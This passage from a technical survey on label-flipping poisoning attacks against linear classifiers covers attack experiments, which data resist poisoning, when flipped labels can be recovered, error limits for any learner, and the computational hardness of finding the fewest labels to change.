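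El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that their procedure is optimal for each update, though not for the whole training run. The proof is sound when the attacker may flip every label they handle. If the attacker may flip only some of those labels, the published procedure can miss a more damaging flip.

The experiments used two-class logistic regression on the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST and on aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Flipping 0.1% of the labels in each pass reduced accuracy by about 6%, and flipping 25% reduced it to the level of random guessing. With all ten classes, flipping 5% reduced accuracy by 10% to 19%. For the same total number of flips, an attacker did more damage with access to more of the data, flipping a smaller share of it, because there were more labels to choose from.

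The 0.1% applies to each pass through the data, so it differs from the flip rate of a fixed training set. Training ran for 200 passes, and the attacker chose new flips each time while the old ones returned to their correct values. With 5,000 images, 0.1% is five labels per pass, but as many as 1,000 different images, or 20% of the data, could carry a false label at some point. An adversary who alters the labels once, before training begins, cannot change the flips as training proceeds.

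### Which data resist

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the flip rate at which a linear SVM became useless ranged from about 17% to 44% across their data sets, even with the same attack and number of examples. They attributed the variation to how the examples are arranged in feature space but did not measure which property was responsible.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for such properties using a related attack, in which the adversary adds optimised examples instead of flipping existing labels. They first solved a simple case exactly, with one feature, two equally common classes, and bell-shaped distributions of equal width. The best attack in this case places all its false examples at the two extremes of the permitted range and gives each the label of the opposite side. Depending on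 the budget, this either shifts the classifier's threshold or reverses its direction.

Their formula shows why flipped labels do less damage when the classes are farther apart. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, the clean error is 2.3%, and shifting the threshold by one standard deviation raises it to 8.0%. If the averages are eight standard deviations apart, the same shift leaves the error below 0.1%, because hardly any examples lie between the old and new thresholds. Reversing the classifier also becomes harder, since the reversed rule would have a very large loss on the clean examples.

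For data with many features, Suya and colleagues projected both the data and the region where the adversary may place examples onto the direction of the clean classifier's weights. They then divided the distance between the class averages by the standard deviation within the classes and, separately, by the width of the region. The next table gives their results for linear SVMs when the adversary added examples equal to 3% of the training set.

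| Data set | Clean error | Added error, in points | Separation ÷ standard deviation | Separation ÷ permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
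| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The filtered Enron data are the most relevant to separable problems. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the boundary learned from clean data, which made a linear classifier almost perfect. The attack still raised its error by 33 percentage points. A hyperplane that separates the classes offers little protection if the gap between them is small compared with the spread of the data.

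Adult shows the reverse, with a high clean error and little added damage. However, it fits the pattern only because the researchers calculated the ratios from the test examples that the clean classifier got right. With all test examples, the ratios for Adult no longer matched the added error.

A general bound on the poisoned classifier's error explains why the permitted width matters. The poisoned classifier minimises the total loss on the clean and added examples, so its total loss on them cannot exceed the clean classifier's. Since hinge loss is never less than the number of mistakes, the poisoned classifier's error is at most the clean classifier's average loss on clean data plus the poisoning rate times the largest loss that an added example can cause. Wide separation between the classes reduces the first term, and a narrow permitted region reduces the second.

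An adversary who only flips labels cannot place an example at the edge of the permitted region unless a real one is already there, so the Enron result may overstate the damage from flipping 3% of the labels. Well-separated classes with low variance should help against flips too, because fewer examples lie near the boundary and a given shift in it misclassifies fewer of them.

Suya and colleagues describe their results on real data as correlations, but they also varied the features while keeping the task the same. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of increasing quality. Better features increased both ratios and reduced the damage. The correlation between each ratio and the added error was −0.98.

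## Which flipped labels can be identified at all

Attack experiments measure the damage to particular learners, but some flips are impossible for any learner to identify, because a different rule would have produced the same labels without an adversary. A learner can undo other flips with certainty. A one-dimensional example shows both kinds.

### A threshold on a line

Twenty training examples lie at the points 1 to 20 on a line. Points 1 to 10 have the clean label −1, and points 11 to 20 have the clean label +1. The true rule gives −1 up to some threshold and +1 beyond it, and the adversary flipped at most two labels. The learner is given both of these facts but not the threshold, which is 10.

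Suppose the adversary flips the labels of 3 and 18. The true threshold, 10, then contradicts two observed labels. Moving it to 9 or 11 adds a third contradiction, and every other threshold contradicts at least four. Only the true threshold is consistent with a limit of two flips, so the learner can restore both labels with certainty.

If the adversary instead flips the labels of 11 and 12, the observed labels are −1 up to 12 and +1 from 13, which looks like clean data. Threshold 12 contradicts no labels, thresholds 11 and 13 contradict one each, and thresholds 10 and 14 contradict two each, so the learner cannot rule out any of the five. These thresholds agree on sixteen of the points but disagree on 11, 12, 13 and 14, so the learner cannot determine the true labels of those four, even though the observed labels of 13 and 14 are correct.

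Of the 190 ways to flip exactly two of the twenty labels, 118 allow full recovery. The other 72 are the pairs that include a point from 9 to 12, plus the pairs {7, 8} and {13, 14}. Two flips chosen at random would therefore be fully correctable 62% of the time, but an adversary would choose one of the 72 pairs that prevent full recovery.

### Recovery as error correction

Laxman and colleagues' comparison with coding theory can be made exact. A labelling of the training examples is admissible if some permitted classifier produces it. In the example, the admissible labellings are the 21 that a threshold can produce. The distance between two labellings is the number of examples on which they differ.

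The learner is guaranteed to recover the clean labels, whichever ones the adversary flips, if and only if every other admissible labelling is more than 2k flips away from them. If another admissible labelling is within 2k flips, the adversary can flip half of the labels on which the two differ. The result is within k flips of both labellings, so the learner can't tell which is clean. If every other admissible labelling is more than 2k flips away, the observed labels are still within k flips of the clean ones, so they are more than k flips from every alternative. The learner can then rule out all the alternatives, because the adversary can make at most k flips.

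A code designer spaces the valid messages far enough apart to meet this condition. In a training set, the features and the family of classifiers fix the spacing, and for hyperplanes without a margin it is the minimum, a single flip. Suppose a hyperplane separates the clean data and we slide it towards the positive class without turning it. Just past the first positive example it reaches, it separates a labelling that differs from the clean one by a single flip. If it reaches several examples at once, a slight tilt lets it pass one of them first, unless they are exact duplicates, which no hyperplane can split.

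An adversary who can flip one label can therefore always choose one whose flip leaves the data separable. In the eight-point picture of the first section, flipping any label except those of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) has this effect. Collecting more examples does not remove the problem, because a larger data set also has an example nearest to the boundary.

### What a margin adds

If the clean data have margin γ, two examples with opposite clean labels are at least 2γ apart, because each lies at least γ from the hyperplane, on opposite sides. So if two examples closer than 2γ have opposite observed labels, at least one of those labels is false, but the pair alone doesn't show which. If the adversary can flip at most k labels, and an example has more than k neighbours closer than 2γ with the opposite observed label, then its own label must be false. Otherwise all those neighbours' labels would be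 false, and the adversary would have flipped more than k.

Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, apply the same distance test to classifiers of any shape. They link every two oppositely labelled examples that are closer than twice the margin, then look for the smallest set of examples that includes at least one from each linked pair. For unrestricted classifiers, this is the smallest set that must be removed to make the data consistent with the margin. For hyperplanes, its size is only a lower bound on the number of flips, because hyperplanes are less flexible and may not fit the remaining examples.

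A margin can also make recovery certain. A group of examples is tight if you can get from any member to any other by moving between members in steps shorter than 2γ. A separator with margin γ cannot split a tight group, because one of the steps would have to cross the empty slab of width 2γ around the separator.

Suppose the adversary flips at most k labels, and the data form two clusters of more than 2k examples each, both too tight for a separator with margin γ to split. If the learner accepts only such separators, every admissible labelling gives all the examples in a cluster the same label, so there are at most four labellings. Any two of them differ on at least one whole cluster, and therefore on more than 2k examples, which meets the condition for certain recovery. The learner can recover the true labels by taking the majority label in each cluster. With 1,000 examples and 50 flips,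 each cluster needs at least 101 examples.

The eight points form two clusters of four, and the points within each cluster are connected by steps of length 1. Any required margin above 0.5 therefore forces each cluster to have a single true label, so the learner can recover any one flipped label by majority vote. But if the adversary flips two of the four labels on the right, that cluster is tied, and the learner cannot tell whether the cluster is positive or all eight examples are negative. If the learner also knows that both classes are present, only two labellings remain. They differ on all eight points, so the learner can correct up to three flips.

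*Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) proves a version of this for distributions instead of finite samples. A separator with a margin cannot cut a convex region that the data fill, since a straight line between two points on opposite sides would cross the boundary inside the region, where the margin allows no data. If the data come from K equally common clusters of this kind, two admissible rules can differ only on whole clusters, so the fraction of the data on which they differ is a multiple of 1/K. A flip rate of η can make two rules indistinguishable only if they differ on at most 2η of the data. With η = 5% and fewer than ten equal clusters, any two distinct rules differ on more than 10% of the data, so large samples allow full recovery.

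### Answering only where every candidate agrees

Real data seldom fall into a few large, tight clusters, so a learner usually cannot recover every label. It may still be able to determine most of them with certainty, as it could for sixteen points on the line after the damaging attack. Balcan and colleagues developed a general method for doing this and proved that no other method does better.

Their learner keeps as candidates all classifiers in the family that contradict at most a fraction η of the observed labels. At a point x, it answers if all candidates give the same label and abstains otherwise. The points where it answers form the agreement region. If the adversary stayed within the budget, the true classifier h* is one of the candidates, so a unanimous answer must match h*. The answer is therefore guaranteed to be correct, not merely stable, on new points as well as training examples.

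The learner does not need to know the budget beforehand. For each x, it finds the smallest number of observed labels that a classifier can contradict while predicting +1 at x, and does the same for −1. It returns the label with the smaller count, which is certain to be correct for every budget below the larger count. For hyperplanes, computing these counts can take a very long time.

When the labels of points 11 and 12 on the line are flipped, the threshold 12 contradicts no labels and gives +1 at 16. The best threshold that gives −1 there is 16, which contradicts four labels. The learner therefore returns +1 at 16, which is guaranteed to be correct if the adversary flipped at most three labels. At 11 it returns −1, which is guaranteed to be correct only if the adversary flipped at most one. That answer is wrong, but the guarantee does not apply because the adversary flipped two labels.

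#### The region that no attack can reach

The agreement region depends on the observed labels, which the adversary influences. A user may want to know before any attack which points the learner will get right whichever labels the adversary flips. Balcan and colleagues proved that, at budget η, these are exactly the points on which all classifiers in the 2η-ball around h* agree, where the ball contains every classifier in the family that differs from h* on at most a fraction 2η of the training examples.

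One half of the proof starts with a candidate h that remains after some attack. This candidate contradicts at most ηn observed labels, and at most ηn observed labels are false. So h differs from h* on at most 2ηn examples and belongs to the ball. Wherever all classifiers in the ball agree, all candidates agree too, so the learner answers.

For the other half, take a point x outside the region. Some h in the ball gives x a different label from h*. The adversary flips the labels of half the points on which h and h* disagree, so that each of the two contradicts at most ηn observed labels. The same observed data could have come from h* or from h, with the adversary within budget either way. A learner that guarantees a label for x must therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. This holds for any learner, so no method can guarantee answers on a larger region.

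Balcan and colleagues let the adversary replace whole examples, including their features. But the first half of the proof holds even for an adversary that does more than flip labels, and the second half uses only label flips. The region where we can be certain about individual points is therefore the same whether or not the adversary can change the features.

On the line, the 2η-ball around the threshold 10 contains the thresholds from 6 to 14. The learner is guaranteed to answer correctly at twelve points, 1 to 6 and 15 to 20. The adversary can put any of the other eight in doubt, but never more than four at a time, because two thresholds that each contradict at most two labels are at most four apart.

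Blum and Saless study an adversary that only adds examples. Such an adversary does best by adding nothing, because extra examples can only eliminate candidate classifiers. With b additions allowed, the region depends on classifiers that differ from h* on at most b of the original examples. Flipping labels is more effective. With b flips the limit is 2b, because each flip counts both against h* and in favour of a rival. In the example on the line, the learner is in doubt only about points 9 to 12 if the adversary does nothing. By flipping two labels, the adversary can extend this range down to 7 or up to 14.

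The learner cannot compute the guaranteed region directly because it does not know h*. Balcan and colleagues give a cautious estimate from the observed data, consisting of every point on which all classifiers with observed error up to 3η agree. These classifiers include the whole ball, since any classifier in it differs from h* on at most 2ηn examples and flipped labels add at most ηn more errors. With points 11 and 12 flipped, the classifiers are the thresholds from 6 to 18, which agree on points 1 to 6 and on 19 and 20. The learner can thus confirm that eight of the region's twelve points belong to it.

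### How much of the data is certain

When the points lie on a line, an adversary who can flip k labels can put in doubt the labels of the 2k points nearest the threshold on each side. With two flips among twenty points, that is eight points, or 40%. In general, if the adversary can flip a fraction η of the labels, the share in doubt is 4η, regardless of the sample size.

For rules on a line that change sign up to c times, Blum and Saless prove that roughly (b + 1)c/ε clean examples are enough to leave at most a share ε of new points in doubt when the adversary can add b examples. Their proof uses narrow intervals on both sides of every sign change. Once each interval contains at least b + 1 clean examples, a classifier that gets a whole interval wrong disagrees with more than b examples and is ruled out. Every remaining candidate must therefore change sign close to where the true rule does,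 and because only c changes are allowed, it cannot change sign elsewhere. When labels can flip, the same argument requires 2k + 1 examples in each interval.

In higher dimensions, the size of the region depends on how many points small changes to h* can affect. The disagreement coefficient measures this as the share of points on which some classifier in a ball around h* differs from h*, divided by the ball's radius. For hyperplanes through the centre and data spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, it is at most π√d. Balcan and colleagues work out the case d = 9 with 1% of the data corrupted. Allowing 0.1% for sampling error, the radius is 2 × 1% + 0.1% = 2.1%. The share of points in doubt is then at most π × 3 × 0.021, or 19.8%, so the learner is certain on over 80%. Ignoring constants, keeping the sampling error ε to 0.1% requires about d/ε² examples, or nine million.

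The bound is somewhat pessimistic. Hyperplanes that differ from the true hyperplane h* on at most 2.1% of the points are within 3.8 degrees of it, so only points within 3.8 degrees of h* are in doubt. In nine dimensions, that is about 14% of the points. The share grows quickly with the dimension, because random points in high dimensions lie close to any given hyperplane. At d = 100, the same 1% of corrupted labels leaves about half the points in doubt, and from d = 230 the general bound gives no information.

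Blum and Saless point out that the agreement region stops being useful when the family of classifiers is very flexible. If two classifiers fit the training data perfectly but disagree about x, the learner must abstain on x, even with no adversary. Hyperplanes have this problem when there are at most d + 1 examples, and an adversary who can flip just one label then typically leaves every training label in doubt.

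Their remedy is to attach a second condition to each answer. The learner reports that its label is correct if the adversary corrupted at most b examples and the true classifier's complexity is below a stated level. If complexity is measured as the inverse of the margin, the second condition is that the true margin is at least r, and the user has to decide whether a smaller margin is plausible.

### Limits on the error of any learner

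A learner that must label every point will make mistakes on the points in doubt. The simplest choice is a minimum-disagreement classifier, which contradicts as few observed labels as possible. Since h* contradicts at most k observed labels, so does this classifier. Wherever the two differ on a training point, either this classifier contradicts the observed label or that label is false, so it gets at most 2k of the clean training labels wrong. With enough examples, its error on new clean data is at most about 2η.

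The adversary can come very close to this limit. If it flips the labels of 12 and 13 on the line, the threshold 13 contradicts only the label of 11, while every other threshold contradicts at least two labels. The minimum-disagreement learner must choose 13, so two flipped labels lead it to misclassify three points: 11, 12 and 13. If the adversary flips the labels of 13 and 14 instead, the thresholds 10 and 14 tie with two contradictions each, and a learner that picks 14 misclassifies four points.

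#### Why no learner can get below η

If two classifiers disagree on a fraction 2η of the data and either could be the true one, an adversary can make the observed data the same in both cases by flipping half of the labels where they disagree. Any prediction on those points is wrong in one of the two cases, so the learner's errors in the two cases add up to at least 2η. Its error is therefore at least η in one of them.

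A learner can keep both errors down to η by agreeing with each classifier on half of the disputed share, but a deterministic learner can't do this if the share is a single point. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are identical copies of a chain letter, and the adversary can flip 50 labels. It flips the labels of half the copies, leaving 50 labelled "spam" and 50 "not spam", so the labels don't show whether the chain letter is spam. A deterministic classifier must give all the copies the same label and may misclassify 10% of the messages. A classifier that tosses a coin for each copy misclassifies 5% on average. The limit for deterministic classifiers is therefore 2η, which the minimum-disagreement classifier attains. Blanc shows that such heavily repeated points are the only obstacle, and that without them a deterministic classifier can do about as well as a randomised one.

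By the same argument, if another admissible labelling lies exactly 2k flips from the clean one, no repair method can guarantee fewer than k false training labels on average. Leaving the observed labels unchanged already guarantees at most k. A better guarantee requires a condition that rules out the other labelling, such as a margin. A classifier is still useful for new points, which have no observed labels.

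#### A learner that reaches η

Blanc's learner for label flips looks for a classifier h that is close enough to every rule c in the family, rather than one that contradicts the fewest observed labels. For each c, h may differ from c on no more training examples than the number of observed labels that c contradicts. The true rule contradicts only the flipped labels, of which there are at most k, so h is wrong about at most k of the clean training labels.

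When the labels of 13 and 14 are flipped on the line, the threshold 12 satisfies the condition. It contradicts four observed labels, more than the budget allows, so it cannot be the true threshold. The learner still does better to choose 12 than either of the two possible thresholds, 10 and 14, because 12 differs from each of them on only two points, while choosing the wrong one of the two would misclassify four.

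A randomised classifier that meets the condition always exists. Given any weights on the rules in the family, let h be their weighted majority vote. At an example where a share p of the weight favours +1, a rule drawn according to the weights differs from the vote with probability min(p, 1 − p). It differs from the observed label with probability p or 1 − p, which is at least as large. So h meets the condition on average over the rules. Because this holds for all weights, the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees a random mixture of majority votes that meets the condition for every rule at once. So that the result carries over to new data, Blanc limits each vote to about 1/ε² rules. The error is then at most η + ε, given roughly d/ε⁴ examples.

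The result is generally not in the original family, and Blanc proves that this is unavoidable. Suppose a rule labels exactly one of twenty equally common points positive, and the adversary flips that label, so all the observed labels are negative. A learner that answers −1 everywhere has an error of 5%. A learner restricted to the family has to guess which point is positive. A wrong guess mislabels two of the twenty points, so guessing at random gives an expected error of 9.5%.

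#### Why malicious noise has different limits

Several papers give η/(1 − η), or half that, as the best achievable error under malicious noise, where the adversary may replace a randomly selected fraction η of the examples. If two classifiers differ on a share q of the clean data, the adversary must again balance the labels there to hide which one is true. About (1 − η)q of the sample consists of genuine examples from this share, and the adversary has to insert as many with the opposite label. It can do this only if (1 − η)q ≤ η, which gives q ≤ η/(1 − η).

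An adversary that flips labels can dispute a share of 2η, because each flip removes a correct label and adds a false one. When η is small, this is almost twice the share in the other model. In both models, a deterministic classifier can be wrong on the entire disputed share if that share is a single point, and a randomised classifier can be wrong on half of it.

| Model | Best deterministic error | At η = 5% | Best randomised error | At η = 5% |
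|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial label noise | 2η | 10% | η | 5% |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 5.3% | η/(2(1 − η)) | 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, unknown distribution of features | 2η | 10% | 3η/2 | 7.5% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution of features | 2η | 10% | η | 5% |

Blanc proved that the last of these limits can be reached but left open how to do so efficiently. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, solved this with a polynomial-time method that repeatedly calls a routine for finding a classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. Their second method, for hyperplanes and Gaussian features, does not need this routine, but its running time is roughly d^(1/ε²).

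Kearns and Li's 1993 construction attains the lower limit of η/(2(1 − η)) for malicious noise on four specially chosen points. Li shows that the limit also holds for well-behaved data with a margin. The construction for this case has two ball-shaped regions and two perpendicular hyperplanes, both with margin γ. The hyperplanes agree on the first ball and disagree on the second, which contains at most η/(1 − η) of the data. The adversary balances the labels in the second ball, so no learner can tell which hyperplane is true.

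Widening the margin does not change this limit, which arises because the second ball holds so little of the data. A separator with a margin cannot cut a cluster, so the adversary can make two rules indistinguishable only if some cluster is small enough for it to split its labels evenly. If all clusters hold equal shares of the data, Li's bound requires at least (1 − η)/η of them, or nineteen at η = 5%. At the same η, an adversary that flips labels needs only ten clusters, because it can flip half the labels in one of them.

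## Searching for the fewest labels to change

If an adversary flipped at most k labels, a linear classifier that disagrees with the fewest observed labels gets at most 2k of the clean training labels wrong. Finding such a classifier means finding the smallest set of labels that can be flipped to make the data linearly separable. Even an exact search can recover the wrong labels, because the adversary can choose flips that make another classifier disagree with fewer observed labels than the true classifier h* does. In practice, the search is often too slow to finish.

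### One switch for each label

The search can be written as an optimisation problem with a binary variable δᵢ for each example. It equals 1 if the learner changes the observed label yᵢ and 0 if the learner keeps it. The problem is to choose w, b and all the δᵢ so as to

- minimise δ₁ + … + δₙ,
- subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + Mδᵢ ≥ 1 for every example i,

where M is a large constant such as 1,000. When δᵢ = 0, the hyperplane must put example i on the side its label calls for. When δᵢ = 1, the term M satisfies the constraint wherever the example lies. Because w and b are real numbers and the δᵢ are whole numbers, this is a mixed-integer program.

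The program is exact if M is large enough. Each setting of the δᵢ represents one set of labels to change, and it satisfies the constraints only if some hyperplane fits all the other labels. For the eight points with (3, 0) marked −1, the minimum is 1, reached only by changing the label of (3, 0).

There are 2ⁿ settings of the δᵢ, so solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying them all. The solver first lets each δᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The minimum of that program is a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then picks one δᵢ, solves the program with it fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and discards any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best solution found so far.

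The lower bounds here are very weak. Setting w and b to zero and every δᵢ to 1/M satisfies all the relaxed constraints, with an objective value of n/M. With 1,000 examples and M = 1,000, the first linear program therefore gives a lower bound of at most one label change, even if 200 labels are false. The bounds improve only after the solver has fixed many of the variables, and by then it has many branches to check.

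In the relaxed program, which drops the requirement that each δᵢ be a whole number, the smallest value δᵢ can take is the hinge loss on example i divided by M. Solving this program therefore minimises the total hinge loss.

*A Mathematical Programming approach to Binary Supervised Classification with Label Noise* combines the binary variables with an SVM. Its objective is the sum of three terms: ½‖w‖², a constant C₁ times the total hinge loss under the changed labels, and a constant C₂ times the number of changed labels. Without the last term, the program would relabel most of the examples to bring the hinge loss to zero. With it, an example far on the wrong side of the boundary adds at most C₂ to the objective. This limit has the same effect as the cap in the ramp loss and makes the problem hard for the same reason.

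### Trying every hyperplane

Another exact method enumerates hyperplanes instead of sets of labels, which is possible because hyperplanes can divide n points in only finitely many ways. Any hyperplane can be moved, without crossing a point, until it touches d of them. If no d + 1 points share a hyperplane, a slight tilt can then put each of the d touched points on the side that matches its label. So the method only needs to check the hyperplane through every set of d points and count the misclassified points among the other n − d.

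He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, proved that this search always finds the minimum and built an algorithm on it. If a hyperplane contradicts m labels, swapping its positive and negative sides gives one that contradicts n − d − m, so the algorithm halves the work by not checking the swapped version separately. Its running time grows in proportion to n^(d+1).

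This is practical only when d is small. For 1,000 points in the plane, there are 499,500 lines to check, which takes half a second at a million lines per second. In ten dimensions, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ hyperplanes, and checking them at the same rate would take eight billion years.

The real data sets that He and Little solved exactly had between two and six features. On the largest, with 975 examples and three features, the exact classifier contradicted 54 labels and an SVM contradicted 58. On a set of 89 examples with six features, the exact classifier contradicted four labels and the SVM eight. For 150 examples with three features, He and Little give a worst-case time of 1.2 seconds for their method and estimate about 317 years for an earlier branch-and-bound method. A general mixed-integer solver was faster than the branch-and-bound method on small data sets, but its running time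 was hard to predict.

The exact classifier also had higher accuracy on held-out examples for most of the data sets. But no adversary had altered these labels, so the result shows only that fitting ordinary data exactly does not always lead to overfitting.

### Hardness in the worst case

Even finding a hyperplane that comes close to the minimum is hard in the worst case. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, and Guruswami and Raghavendra proved the key results in 2006. Suppose that some hyperplane agrees with 99% of the labels. Finding one that agrees with even 51% is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method would also solve every NP-complete problem efficiently. The same holds for any figure below 100% in place of 99% and any figure above 50% in place of 51%. Agreeing with half the labels is trivial, since either "always +1" or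 "always −1" does so.

The theorem concerns observed labels, but it also limits how well an efficient method can recover the clean ones. At a flip rate of 1%, a hyperplane that agrees with 52% of the clean labels must agree with at least 51% of the observed labels, so an efficient method for achieving the first would also achieve the second.

Later work showed that the problem remains hard even when the true rule is simpler or the learner may return a somewhat richer classifier. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, proved the same result for data in which the rule behind 99% of the labels is a monomial, which makes an example positive exactly when certain features all have required values. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds*, extended the result to learners that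 may return a curved boundary given by a polynomial of any fixed degree. Talwar notes that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, similar limits apply to learners that may return any classifier.

All these theorems concern the worst possible arrangement of points. Their proofs construct data sets that encode other hard problems, and real data may be much easier.

### A graph problem written as training data

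Gupta and colleagues use such an encoding in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. They search for the fewest training labels to change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and also gives a target point a chosen label. The integer program is the same as before, with one extra constraint for the target.

They start from the vertex cover problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. In their example, a triangle, the smallest covers have two vertices, because a single vertex leaves the opposite edge uncovered.

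The encoding uses one training example for each vertex and one for each edge:

| Example | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | +1 |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | +1 |
| Edge 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | +1 |
| Target | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 wanted |

The weights w = (−1, −1, −1, 3) with b = 0 fit all six training labels but give the target +1. Suppose for now that b must be zero. To give the target −1, the fourth weight w₄ must be negative. Fitting the label of edge 1–2 requires w₁ + w₂ + w₄ > 0, so w₁ or w₂ must then be positive. But a positive w₁ contradicts the label of vertex 1, and likewise for w₂ and vertex 2. For every edge, the adversary therefore has to change the label of the edge or of at least one of its ends. Changing an edge's label never reduces the total number of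 changes, because changing the label of one of its ends instead is also a single change and may deal with other edges too.

The minimum number of label changes is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for the triangle. If the adversary changes the labels of vertices 1 and 2, the weights (3, 3, −1, −1) fit all six labels and classify the target as −1. The same construction works for any graph, so a fast method for finding the fewest label changes would also find the smallest vertex cover.

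The published proof allows b to take any value, which breaks the argument. With w = (9, 9, 9, 9) and b = −10, the vertices score −1, the edges 17 and the target −1, so no label has to change. Adding copies of the point (0, 0, 0, 0) with the label +1 repairs the proof, provided there are too many to change within the budget. These copies force b to be at least zero. If vertices 1 and 2 keep their labels and the target gets −1, then w₁ + b, w₂ + b and w₄ + b are all negative. Summing them gives w₁ + w₂ + w₄ + b < −2b ≤ 0, but edge 1–2 requires w₁ + w₂ + w₄ + b to be positive.

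### Gaussian features

The problem can be hard even without a contrived arrangement of points. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) studied features drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and hyperplanes through the origin. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the lowest possible error on the observed labels, for any c > 0.

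The proof assumes that the Learning With Errors problem takes nearly exponential time to solve. The problem is to distinguish a long list of modular linear equations in a secret vector, each with a small random error on the right-hand side, from a list whose right-hand sides are purely random. Huang and Juba turn each right-hand side into a label of +1 or −1. If the right-hand sides are random, every hyperplane is wrong about half the time. If there is a secret vector, the hyperplane perpendicular to it does slightly better than guessing, so a good enough learner could tell the two kinds of list apart.

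*Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) had earlier proved, under a different assumption, that getting within ε of the lowest error takes time at least d raised to a multiple of log(1/ε).

In Huang and Juba's construction, even the best hyperplane is wrong on nearly half the labels. The pattern is much clearer when an adversary has flipped only 1% or 5% of them. For Gaussian features, Huang and Juba cite polynomial-time algorithms whose error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible. Their theorem therefore allows fairly accurate learning at low flip rates, though not finding the exact minimum for all data.

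### Deleting conflicts

When the dimension is low and flips are few, the learner can avoid the exact search by deleting examples. The method relies on a theorem Paul Kirchberger published in 1903, which states that a data set is linearly separable if every group of d + 2 examples in it is. Inseparable data therefore contains a conflict, a group of at most d + 2 examples that no hyperplane can separate. Since h* separates the clean labels of any group, every conflict contains at least one flipped label.

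Linear programming finds a conflict quickly. If no hyperplane separates the classes, some point is both a weighted average of positive examples and a weighted average of negative ones. The weights must satisfy d equations, one for each coordinate, and two more that make each set of weights add up to 1. Because the linear program has d + 2 equations, it has a solution with at most d + 2 non-zero weights, and the examples with those weights form a conflict.

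The learner deletes all the examples in the conflict, looks for another, and continues until the remaining data are separable. It then trains on what is left. Three bounds follow:

- There are at most k rounds, because each round deletes at least one flipped label.
- The learner deletes at most k(d + 2) examples.
- The final separator contradicts at most k(d + 2) of the clean labels.

To derive the last bound, suppose the procedure takes r rounds. At most k − r flipped labels remain, and the separator fits them all, so it is wrong on those examples' clean labels. It may also be wrong on every deleted example, and there are at most r(d + 2) of those. The separator therefore makes at most k + r(d + 1) errors on the clean labels, which reaches k(d + 2) when r = k.

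The conflicts do not overlap, and every hyperplane contradicts at least one label in each. After r rounds, the adversary must therefore have flipped at least r labels, and every hyperplane must contradict at least r observed labels. The learner's separator contradicts at most r(d + 2), so it is within a factor of d + 2 of the minimum.

The procedure deletes at most 50 examples when the data set has 1,000 examples in three dimensions and ten flipped labels. In 100 dimensions, the bound rises to 1,020, which is more than the whole data set. The guarantee is informative only when the flip rate is below 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions.

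In the eight-point example, (3, 0) is marked −1 but lies between (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are both positive, so the three points form a conflict. The maximum-margin SVM trained on the other five points returns the vertical axis, which matches all eight clean labels. The points (2, 0), (3, 0) and (−2, 0) also form a conflict, because (2, 0) is positive and lies between the other two, which are both marked −1. If the learner knows that only one label is false, it can conclude that the false label is at (3, 0), the only point in both conflicts.

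The result can depend on which conflicts the learner deletes. Suppose the points are 1 to 20 on a line, the true threshold is 10, and the labels of 3 and 18 are flipped. If the learner deletes the conflicts {2, 3, 4} and {17, 18, 19}, every point near the threshold remains and it recovers the true rule. If it instead deletes the conflicts {3, 10, 11} and {12, 18, 20}, no points remain between 9 and 13. A learner that then puts the threshold at 12 misclassifies 11 and 12, whereas the minimum-disagreement classifier would have made no mistakes.

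#### From deletion to an exact search

Deleting whole conflicts removes many correct labels. Instead, the learner can try deleting each member of a conflict separately and repeat the search in every resulting data set. At least one choice removes a label that the minimum-disagreement classifier contradicts, so trying all of them to a depth of k finds the exact minimum. This takes about (d + 2)^k linear programs. In ten dimensions, three flips require about 1,728 linear programs, compared with 166 million ways to choose three labels from 1,000. Fifty flips in the same dimension require about 10⁵⁴ linear programs.

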